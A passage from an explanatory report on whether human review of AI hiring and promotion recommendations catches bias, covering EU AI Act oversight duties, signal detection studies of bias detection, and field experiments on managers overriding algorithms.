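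The EU's Court of Justice has made token review a weaker defence since Green wrote. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the court looked at the whole process of granting a loan, including how the score affected the lender's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, interpret the judgment to mean that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on an automated score, even when a person had real power to decide otherwise. On that reading, an employer whose managers nearly always follow an AI's ranking could fall under Article 22. But an outsider would find it very hard to prove how much the ranking had influenced the managers.

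The EU's AI Act goes further and regulates the review itself. It applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in employment. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For a hiring tool, the provider is typically the software company and the deployer is the employer.

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

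According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it is in use.

None of these duties applies to hiring systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review confirms that the delay covers employment.

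Systems that providers put on the market before the new date will be subject to the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model, so a private employer could buy an older hiring tool in 2028 without taking on the oversight duties. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

### Being aware of bias and correcting it

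The AI Act requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but doesn't specify how often they must avoid it. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat this as a duty to notify and only add a warning to the instructions. They argue that a warning isn't enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. In the NASA flight simulator study, even telling students to verify every instruction did not reduce their errors.

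Article 14 of the Act also places the awareness duty only on providers, who control only some of the causes of automation bias. A provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the employer decides how many applications a recruiter handles and how much time they have. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles together imply that employers share the duty. Even so, some useful measures don't raise awareness. For example, halving a recruiter's caseload might reduce automation bias.

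Proving a breach would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest treating actual automation bias as evidence that the provider or employer failed in its duty. But a single decision rarely reveals such bias, and re-running the process as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for instance, check timestamps to see whether a reviewer spent only seconds on each case.

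A court would also need to know what an unbiased result looks like. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that promises selection rates for minority groups of at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer could reasonably call this result fair or unfair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind the reviewer to the provider's threshold.

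Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act mentions. It leaves out algorithm aversion and selective adherence, so a manager could fully meet the awareness requirement and still override fair recommendations out of prejudice. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may encourage providers to design systems that make people reject too much good advice. They suggest that the focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to accept human mistakes in order to have humans make the decisions. Those mistakes would harm the employer and the applicants.

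A promise of human review can help a system avoid the Act's high-risk rules. Providers may judge for themselves whether a listed system poses little enough risk to be exempt. One ground for exemption is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act sets no standard for this review and that automation bias could undermine it. A tool that checks managers' finished performance ratings might fit this exemption, but one that ranks new applicants would not, because nobody has assessed them yet.

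### Other reasons to keep a person involved

Human review can serve purposes other than correcting bias. Green cites research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising. Green also cites the argument that justice for an individual requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context. An applicant may reasonably want someone to consider their case even if that person is no fairer than the software. But a manager who approves a list without reading it doesn't give applicants that consideration.

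Appeals are a stronger reason for human review than routine checks, and they are easier for the reviewer. A manager checking a ranking has to notice a mistake without knowing where to look, whereas an applicant who appeals can point to it, such as a career break that the software treated as unemployment. Appeals can work even where routine review fails, if applicants know an AI was involved and someone has the authority to change the result. They do little about historical bias that lowers many scores slightly, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

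Naming a responsible manager gives applicants someone to question and gives the manager a reason to take care. But if the manager had no practical way to find the bias, naming one also gives the firm someone to blame, which is the problem Elish describes. Accountability would be fairer if it also covered the executives who bought the system and set the manager's workload.

Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that it doesn't rely on review alone. Article 14 describes oversight as a protection against risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, which include checking training data for bias. Employers must ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If these duties work, managers will have less bias to catch.

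Green responds that such rules require testing the algorithm, but not the algorithm and its reviewer together. Article 26 requires employers to monitor the system but does not explicitly require them to compare its recommendations with managers' final decisions for each group.

The 2026 amendment makes that comparison easier but not compulsory. Under strict conditions, it lets employers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but it states that this "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

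### Showing that review works before relying on it

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency has to assume human review is ineffective until it has evidence that the review works. The proposal doesn't call for taking people out of decisions.

The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all. Some uses would be prohibited. Whether other uses were justified would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

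| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, unless research shows the algorithm helps | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mostly or wholly decides | People decide, unless research shows the algorithm helps |

Hiring and promotion usually need much discretion, and a model trained on prejudiced ratings isn't trustworthy, so under this scheme a firm could not use one for these decisions even with a reviewer. This rule is demanding because managers deciding alone may be more biased than managers using the model. But a firm that knows its model learned from prejudiced ratings can hardly defend using it by saying that a reviewer will catch the biased recommendations.

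If people and an algorithm might work together, the agency would test the combination before adopting it. Researchers would start with laboratory studies of members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then repeat the tests with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would have to show that people can do the checking it expects of them and that the algorithm improves their decisions. After adoption, it would keep monitoring the system, for example by looking for racial disparities in overrides.

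Green would also make the agency publish its evidence and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. Private firms have no obvious equivalent to such a body. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives about a high-risk system, but not to get their agreement.

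Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the AI Act to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. This would be less demanding than testing each oversight arrangement. They consider such testing a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would require it for every high-risk system because of its cost.

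In the earlier example, Reviewer A's random reversals narrowed the gap between men and women from 20 percentage points to 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual level of significance, a firm running such a test would need about 490 men and 490 women, assuming each decision is independent of the others. Without the AI, A might have left a gap of only 4 points. Detecting the difference between a 12-point gap and a 4-point gap would take about 4,900 applicants, because the firm would have to compare separate groups assessed with and without the AI.

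Reviewer A could pass the smaller test without using any judgement, so the firm would also need to find out whether its reviewers chose better people when they overrode the AI. A large employer could collect this evidence within a year, but a department that promotes 20 people a year could not. Under Green's rule, that department would have to use evidence from similar workplaces or do without the AI.

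## Whether a manager can see the bias in the cases they review

Managers in a department that promotes 20 people a year see too few recommendations to judge whether the AI is biased. Supporters of human review expect managers to recognise unfair recommendations, while people who think reviewers pass bias on expect managers to miss them. A manager who can't see a bias can't correct it on purpose, but may still weaken it by accident, for example by reversing recommendations at random.

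Bias against a group is a pattern across many decisions, but a manager usually reviews one case or one shortlist at a time. A low score for one woman may be a fair judgement of her. Her file doesn't show what score the AI would have given a man with the same record.

### Twenty recommendations and two hundred

Suppose equally qualified men and women apply in equal numbers, and an unbiased AI recommends them equally often. By chance alone, a batch of 20 recommended candidates will contain 12 or more men about 25% of the time. A batch of 200 will contain 120 or more men, the same 60% share, only about 0.3% of the time.

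The share of men in a batch of *n* candidates varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 50/√*n* percentage points. This is about 11 points for 20 candidates and 3.5 points for 200, so a ten-point excess of men is ordinary in a batch of 20 but very unusual in a batch of 200.

Now suppose the AI is biased, and each candidate it recommends has a 60% chance of being a man. Of the managers who see 20 recommendations each, about a quarter will see at least as many women as men. The table shows what happens if managers raise the alarm only when an unbiased AI would produce that many men less than 5% of the time.

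| | 20 recommendations | 200 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Men needed to raise the alarm | 15 | 113 |
| Chance of catching the biased AI | 13% | 86% |

A manager who fills two jobs a year from shortlists of five needs two years to see 20 recommendations and 20 years to see 200. A firm with 20 such managers collects 200 in one year, so it can find a bias that none of them could find alone. The firm also has to know who applied, because if 60% of the qualified applicants were men, a fair AI would recommend about 120 men in 200 recommendations.

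*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone checks single outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone studies the system's behaviour over time and can have it redesigned or retrained. It treats fairness between groups as something to monitor across many tasks. This is outcome monitoring, which means checking the results of many decisions for disparities instead of judging each case alone.

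Reading every case more carefully may not help a manager who doubts an AI's recommendations. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. They often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they could look for mistakes where they knew the AI was weak, but a manager can only do this for a bias they already know about.

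### Hits, misses and false alarms

Some cases contain evidence of bias, such as two similar candidates with different scores. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to analyse how people respond to such evidence. In this analysis, a hit is an objection to an unfair recommendation, a miss is a failure to object to one, and a false alarm is an objection to a fair recommendation.

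Someone has to choose a standard of fairness before counting a manager's hits and false alarms. An objection to a list of 12 men and 8 women is a hit if the standard is equal numbers, but it may be a false alarm if most of the qualified applicants were men.

The theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell fair outputs from unfair ones, called sensitivity, from their threshold, which is how much evidence they need before they object. Both can be calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

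sensitivity = *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [*Z*(hit rate) + *Z*(false-alarm rate)]

*Z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so *Z*(50%) is 0 and *Z*(84%) is about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the reviewer can't tell fair from unfair. A threshold above 0 means the reviewer leans towards not objecting.

In an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, participants screened eight applicants for each of two jobs. They saw each applicant's photo, name and short career history, along with a score from a hiring algorithm. In the biased version, each Turkish applicant scored 10 points below an equally qualified German and never reached the final selection. Afterwards, 54 of the 130 people who had used this version said that it favoured Germans, as did 15 of the 130 who had used the unbiased version.

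The hit rate was therefore 42% and the false-alarm rate 12%, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.0 and a threshold of about 0.7. Each person gave only one answer, so these values describe the group, not any individual. The table shows what the theory predicts if the threshold or the sensitivity changes.

| | Report bias when it is there | Report bias when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 42% | 12% |
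| Same sensitivity, threshold of 0 | 69% | 31% |
| Same sensitivity, threshold of −0.5 | 84% | 50% |
| Double the sensitivity, same false alarms | 78% | 12% |

Urging managers to be vigilant may only lower their threshold for objecting. A general warning about discrimination contains no new information about any candidate. It suggests that bias is common or that missing it has serious consequences, and in signal detection theory either belief lowers the threshold. Managers then catch more unfair systems but also object to more fair ones. If they complain about half of a firm's fair tools, the firm will learn little from their complaints. A warning could still improve managers' ability to tell unfair systems from fair ones if it led them to compare files they would otherwise have skipped.

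The 42% may overstate how often managers would notice a bias like this one. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked participants directly whether the algorithm had favoured Germans, which a manager may never be asked. They also showed the equally qualified pairs on the same screen, with names and photos that indicated each applicant's background. But nearly four in five participants had no experience in human resources, and professionals might do better.

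### What moves the threshold

In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity and threshold for the kind of decision managers make, although the decisions supposedly came from a panel of supervisors instead of an AI. Participants first learned that an employee deserved a pay rise if the average of three performance scores was above 3.5. Each then reviewed 256 decisions, shown with the employee's name, portrait and scores, and flagged those that might be biased. In the first study, the panel refused a rise to half of the women who deserved one and gave a rise to half of the men who didn't.

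Sensitivity averaged 1.66 and the threshold 0.15, which corresponds to flagging roughly 75% of the unfair decisions and 16% of the fair ones. People can evidently detect unfair decisions well when they know the exact rule and can see all the scores, but hiring managers rarely have such a rule.

Participants flagged refusals more readily than rises, whether or not the decision was fair. They also suspected bias more readily when a woman was refused or a man got a rise, which fits the common stereotype of workplace discrimination. Across the studies, harm mostly affected participants' threshold for flagging bias and had only a small effect on their sensitivity to it. A manager with the same tendencies would double-check a woman's rejection but might overlook a weak man on the shortlist, although the same bias can cause both mistakes.

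In a second study, the panel favoured women for about half of the participants. These participants lost most of their tendency to suspect bias in favour of men, but they did not start suspecting the opposite. The panel never refused a woman who deserved a rise, but it refused half of the deserving men. Yet on a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated unfair refusals at 2.71 for women and 3.14 for men. After 256 decisions, they had picked up the direction of the bias but badly underestimated its size. A manager who expects an AI to discriminate against women could be similarly slow to notice one that favours them.

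Women were slightly less sensitive than men in both studies, contrary to the idea that experiencing discrimination makes people better at detecting it. Jakob and colleagues suspect that the men and women who sign up for online studies differ in other ways. Still, the result gives firms no reason to assume that a woman on the hiring panel will spot a bias against women that her colleagues miss.

An AI's advice can also move the threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying the theme was there, with a threshold 0.19 to 0.34 lower. The recommendations had no significant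 effect on sensitivity or overall accuracy. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as those working alone, but took 48.5 seconds per set of words, compared with 28.9 for those who got a simple recommendation.

If recruiters react the same way, an AI could change which mistakes they make without changing their accuracy, and a firm that tracks only accuracy would not notice. Benk and Miller add that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but their thresholds did not differ. This doesn't show whether expertise protects people, which would require comparing how far the AI moves the thresholds of experts and novices. The study also used word puzzles, in which no social group was at a disadvantage.

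### What hides the pattern

In the hiring experiment, managers could recognize the Turkish applicants by their names. In a real system, the AI may instead mark people down for a career break or a postal code, and the manager sees only a candidate with a gap in their record. Hiding names, as Jobindex does, makes the bias even harder to see. It gives recruiters less opportunity to act on their own prejudices, but it also removes the information they would need to compare how the AI treats men and women.

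Even a manager who sees that a decision is wrong has to work out why. Jakob and colleagues divide this judgement into two steps, deciding what the fair outcome would have been and deciding what caused the difference. In their example, a Muslim applicant loses a flat to someone else. The reason may be religion, or the other applicant may have shown sounder finances. An AI's low score for a particular woman can nearly always be explained in a similarly innocent way, such as by less experience or a weaker degree. A language model that adds written reasons can offer such an explanation with every score.

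Managers often see only a shortlist, as in the hiring process that *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019) describes, so they don't see the people the AI treated worst. Suppose the shortlist has 12 men and 8 women. If 100 men and 100 women applied, the AI selected 12% of the men and 8% of the women, but if 120 men and 80 women applied, it selected 10% of each. The manager cannot tell from the list alone whether the AI selected men at a higher rate.

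Managers get feedback on only some of the AI's mistakes. Suppose a manager hires everyone the AI recommends in the earlier example: 50 qualified men, 10 unqualified men and 40 of the 50 qualified women. The manager will find out that the ten unqualified men were mistakes, but will never learn that leaving out the other ten qualified women was also a mistake, because those women will work somewhere else. The AI will look good to the manager because nine in ten of the people hired turn out well.

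The one clue in the results is that all 40 women succeed while ten of the 60 men fail, which suggests that the AI demanded more of women. At the retail chain that Benson, Li and Shue studied, women also outperformed men with the same potential rating, but the researchers had the records of 30,000 employees. A manager who hires a few people a year would struggle to tell such a difference from luck.

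The organisation as a whole lacks feedback too. Firms want to know whether wrong decisions fall mostly on one group, but they rarely have a record of what the right decision would have been, as *using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) points out. Pooling 200 recommendations reveals a disparity but doesn't show which of the rejected people should have been accepted.

### Showing people the group results

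If managers miss bias because they see single cases, a firm could show them the totals. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* with 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. They built a dashboard for an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers, using 10,000 invented candidates and deliberate biases by age, gender and language fluency. The dashboard showed how often the algorithm suggested vacancies to each group, along with other fairness measures, and combined these measures into an overall score. Its main page displayed the three groups with the worst scores.

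Participants chose a characteristic, such as age, and had to name the group that faced the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 got it right. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. HR employees did no better than job seekers, and their years of experience made no difference. People who spent longer on the task did better.

Most people can therefore find a disparity when a screen shows it to them, but many still fail in a first session of about 15 minutes. The study couldn't measure how often they would report a bias that wasn't there, because every participant saw a biased algorithm and knew the task was to find the worst-treated group.

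Finding the group also didn't require understanding the measures. Participants' median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was 43%, and their scores didn't predict whether they found the right group. People already familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard better, but their test scores were hardly higher. The measures are easy to mix up. The dashboard's "impact ratio" is a selection ratio comparing each group with the most favoured one, so a low value is a warning sign, but Verheyden and colleagues at one point describe a high ratio as unfair.

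A manager who only has to report a disparity may not need to understand much else about it. Deciding what to do about it is harder, because the manager has to judge whether the disparity is unjustified and what caused it. Only ten participants used the page the researchers had designed for investigating causes. Other tools, such as the fairness monitor in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), are meant to alert reviewers to particular outputs that may be unfair.

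### Noticing bias and acting on it

People can correct a bias without noticing it. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment, participants could change the algorithm's scores, and those given the biased version made larger changes. Overall, participants lowered the German applicants' scores and raised the Turkish applicants'. But the people who changed the scores most were no more likely to say the algorithm was biased. They may have adjusted individual scores that looked wrong without seeing what those applicants had in common. If so, a firm can't rely on its managers to report a bias, even when their overrides are reducing it.

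Participants who were dissatisfied with the final selection were more likely to report the bias. In the biased version, that selection contained no Turkish applicants, so the bias may have been easier to see in the selection than in a column of scores.

People with more negative feelings towards Turkish people reported bias less often. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach interpret this as a failure to notice, but their analysis included everyone whose algorithm was fair, who had no bias to notice. Those with more negative feelings may have been worse at seeing the bias, or they may have wanted more evidence before calling anything biased. The link was weak, explaining about 5% of the variation in who reported bias.

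People who know about a bias don't always resist it. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, although Gaudeul and colleagues had warned them about it. But in the study by Jussupow and colleagues, evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased AI. One possible reason for the difference is that a general warning doesn't identify which recommendations to reverse, whereas someone who knows the stereotype can recognise it in a particular case.

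Faas and colleagues draw on a framework by Sterz and colleagues in which knowledge is only one of four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer also needs the power to intervene, the motivation to do the job, and enough self-control to do it properly, which tiredness can undermine. A recruiter who has worked out that the AI marks down career breaks may have no way to reopen the applications it rejected, and may have 50 more applications to read before the end of the day.

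## Whether managers decide better when they depart from the recommendation

A recruiter with the time and authority to override an AI may still make the wrong decision. Supporters and critics of human review disagree about whether people override mostly because they have knowledge the AI lacks or because they are prejudiced and overconfident. One way to test this is to look at how overrides turn out, but most studies that do so measure accuracy or profit, not fairness to different groups.

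### Exceptions to a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered questions about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm built from earlier workers' answers and their later performance rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked. The data collected after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

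The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half of the workers left within 99 days, and the firms had paid for several weeks of training by then. The test evidently contained useful information, because workers stayed about 25% longer once a location had introduced it, after allowing for differences between locations and over time.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. They calculated the exception rate by dividing this count by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and number of jobs. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The manager has hired the yellow applicant over seven greens, which counts as seven exceptions. Hiring four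 yellows over all ten greens would have made 40, so the exception rate is 17.5%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions to the hiring test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with 6% to 7% shorter tenure, even among managers at the same location. Managers make some exceptions because they have extra information, such as an impressive interview, and others because they are biased or mistaken. If extra information were the only reason, managers who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. The test also helped less where managers overruled it more often. It lengthened tenure by about 25% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

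Managers sometimes passed over an applicant and hired that person in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Greens hired late stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but this difference was within the margin of error. The evidence was clearer when managers had hired a red first, as the greens they passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red and the yellows about 12% longer. In the six firms that supplied figures for output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, so they do not appear to have gained faster workers in return for shorter tenure.

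The records did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined would appear to have made an exception. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such false exceptions were less likely. But discretion was not assigned at random, so managers who made many exceptions may have faced weaker applicants in ways the data don't show.

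The result is also consistent with some managers using their discretion well. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a minority of bail judges seem to do so, perhaps because they are better at picking out relevant facts that the score omits. Hoffman and colleagues add that a manager's judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs or teamwork, but the jobs they studied involved neither.

The study provides little evidence about fairness between groups, because Hoffman and colleagues did not report whether exceptions helped or harmed women or ethnic minorities. They use "bias" to mean any preference that doesn't serve the firm, such as a liking for applicants who share the manager's hobbies. Tenure can also reflect historical bias. If women leave sooner because their supervisors treat them badly, a test built on past results may give women lower scores, and a manager who hires them anyway will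 appear to have made a mistake.

### How a better AI can get less scrutiny

A manager can usefully override a recommendation only after looking at the case. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a simple model to show why managers may look at fewer cases as an AI improves.

In the model, a candidate is either good or bad, and the AI gives a score *s* between 0 and 1. The reviewer can decide from the score alone, which takes no effort, or examine the application, which takes effort valued at *C* and always reveals the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1. If the score implies a 90% chance that the candidate is good, accepting the candidate without examining the application is worth 0.9 on average, while examining it is worth 1 − *C*. The reviewer therefore examines the application only when the chance that the candidate is good is between *C* and 1 − *C*.

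If good and bad candidates are equally common, that chance is:

chance that the candidate is good = *s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹)

Here *a* is the AI's precision. At *a* = 1 the score contains no information, and as *a* rises, good candidates' scores move towards 1 and bad candidates' towards 0. An AI that recommends everyone with a score above 0.5 is right in 1 − (½)ᵃ of cases.

Suppose the effort is set at 0.2, so the reviewer examines only candidates whose chance of being good is between 20% and 80%. With a precision of 2, the chance equals the score and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the reviewer examines the 60% of candidates who score between 0.2 and 0.8. With a precision of 3, only scores between one third and two thirds give a chance between 20% and 80%, and 26% of candidates fall in that range.

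| AI's precision | AI's own accuracy | Share of cases examined | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% |
| 4 | 94% | 12% | 97.8% |

Dell'Acqua's main theoretical result is that joint accuracy falls as the AI improves from 65% to 75%, because the reviewer stops checking many cases that the AI still gets wrong. Between 75% and 87.5%, joint accuracy hardly changes, but the reviewer examines fewer than half as many applications. A firm that cares only about accuracy might welcome the reduced work.

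Human review is less reassuring if the AI is biased. Reviewers in this model never get an examined case wrong, so all the remaining mistakes are in cases where the AI seemed too certain to need checking. Suppose an AI with a precision of 2 takes 0.1 off every woman's score, and the reviewer doesn't know. The AI alone would recommend 75% of the good men and 64% of the good women. After review, 96% of the good men and 91% of the good women are selected. Review cuts the gap from 11 percentage points to 5 but can't close it, because the bias has pushed some good women's scores too low for anyone to examine their cases. With a precision of 3, review cuts the gap from 9 points to about 4.

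The assumption that examining a case always reveals the truth overstates reviewers' accuracy. Under that assumption, algorithm aversion can only improve decisions, because a reviewer who underrates the AI examines more cases and gets them all right. But the professionals in the European Commission's experiment heavily discounted their AI's advice and still chose worse candidates than the ones it recommended.

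### An experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the theory on 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform. Each recruiter judged whether the applicants in 44 applications for a software engineering job had mathematical ability above a set threshold. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters were paid their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

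Recruiters were randomly assigned to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those with AI knew roughly how accurate it was and practised with feedback before the final 32 applications, which provided the main results. The table gives estimates based on Dell'Acqua's regressions.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
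| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs relied on it too much, and that firms may sometimes get better decisions by giving people a worse AI. But the one-point difference in correct decisions between recruiters with the better AI and those with the worse one could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger on a scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but was only borderline significant.

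The evidence on time is stronger, though it doesn't fit the model well. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as much time as those with no AI, but they should have spent less if a useful AI makes people save effort. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 50% more time than those with none. The weaker AI seems to have made people more careful, perhaps because they were checking its advice as well as the application.

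Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the experiment's results should also be compared with how each AI would have done alone. Recruiters with the 75% AI did no better than the AI itself, and recruiters with the 85% AI did more than ten points worse than theirs. Collins argues that overriding the better AI made the results worse, so firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one rather than try to make them pay attention.

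On a yes/no question, an override either corrects a mistake by the AI or introduces a new one, and the rates in the table give a rough count of each. Out of every 100 applications, recruiters with the 75% AI overrode it about 47 times, correcting 24 mistakes and introducing 23. Recruiters with the 85% AI overrode it about 26 times, correcting 8 mistakes and introducing 18. Recruiters with the weaker AI therefore caught a larger share of its mistakes, as Dell'Acqua's theory predicts, but they also rejected more good advice.

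The count is approximate because it relies on adjusted averages. It implies that recruiters caught 24 of the weaker AI's 25 mistakes, which seems too many for people who were right only 72% of the time without help. Even if the count is off, departing from the 75%-accurate AI did not make recruiters' decisions more accurate overall, and departing from the 85%-accurate AI made them much less accurate.

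Collins also doubts that the difference between the two groups would replicate. Dell'Acqua told one group that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that its AI had performed "well" and made "some". This wording, rather than the accuracy figures, may have changed how recruiters behaved.

Collins's comparison with the AI alone is persuasive for a task with a reliable right answer, such as a maths test score, but most firms have only managers' ratings. Suppose 50 of 100 women deserve promotion, but biased managers rate only 40 of them as deserving it. An AI that reproduces the ratings perfectly will be 100% accurate according to the firm's records. A manager who also promotes the other ten will be right about all 100 women, but the records will show ten mistakes. A firm that judged overrides by those records would take away the manager's discretion in the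 cases where the manager was correcting bias.

Dell'Acqua did not report the recruiters' decisions by the applicants' gender or ethnicity, so the experiment doesn't show whether their overrides favoured any group.

### Overrides of prices and stock

Retailers can test overrides more easily than employers can, because they see the effect on sales within days. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where an algorithm sets prices and managers can impose larger discounts. Managers follow fashion trends that may not yet appear in the data, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can price each country separately.

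In the experiments, Zalando blocked managers' overrides on randomly chosen products and allowed them on the rest. The first experiment covered about 33,000 products and included only overrides that the company's forecasts ranked in the worse half. Blocking these overrides more than tripled profit on those products, although revenue fell by 60% because prices were higher. The managers who proposed the discounts didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't adjust their behaviour.

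The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked all overrides in the treatment group. This had no significant effect on profit overall. But when Huelden and colleagues split the overrides by predicted quality, blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half appeared to raise it, though that estimate was not statistically significant. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, but random assignment makes this stronger evidence about overrides than a comparison of managers who chose how often to override.

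Zalando could tell useful overrides from harmful ones in advance by comparing the profit it expected at the algorithm's price with the profit it expected at the manager's. An employer could try the same with forecasts of candidates' performance, but if those forecasts contained historical bias, the employer would block the overrides that corrected it.

Some managers override an algorithm out of habit. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied Zara, a fashion chain that introduced a tool to recommend price cuts during clearance sales. The tool had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a pilot. Yet in the winter 2010 sales, managers for countries where Zara owned the shops followed only 61.0% of its recommendations, and franchise managers followed 46.4%.

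Before they had the tool, managers usually cut a price when they expected stock to outlast the sale. They kept doing so even when the tool calculated that selling fewer items at a higher price would bring in more money. The median recommendation was no price cut, while managers' median cut was about 20%. Managers in the countries with Zara's own shops were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the recommendation for each extra week that stock was likely to last. Their pay rose with revenue, so they had a financial reason to follow good advice.

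Zara changed the screen to show managers the revenue measure that the tool was designed to maximise, but this made no detectable difference. A later change added the manager's own result from the previous year for comparison. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the share followed by managers of Zara's own shops. Revenue also improved over the period, but Zara had changed the screen for everyone at once, so it isn't possible to tell from the figures whether following the tool more often caused the increase.

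A hiring manager who overrides the AI out of habit could bring back a hiring pattern the firm is trying to end. Suppose managers have always preferred people who worked for a direct competitor, and the firm buys an AI that ignores this experience because it doesn't predict success. If most people with that background are men, managers who override the AI to follow their old preference will favour men again, even if they don't want to discriminate.

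Managers may have more to contribute when past data is a poor guide to the future. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha report an experiment at a car parts retailer in which managers' overrides of a data-driven tool significantly reduced profitability overall. Managers did worse than the tool on mature and declining products, but better on products whose sales were still growing. One likely reason is that growing products have a short sales history, so the tool has less data to learn from. The same might apply when a firm hires for a new kind of job, but the experiment covered only retail products.

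### People and AI together, compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI, much as a manager does when reviewing an AI recommendation.

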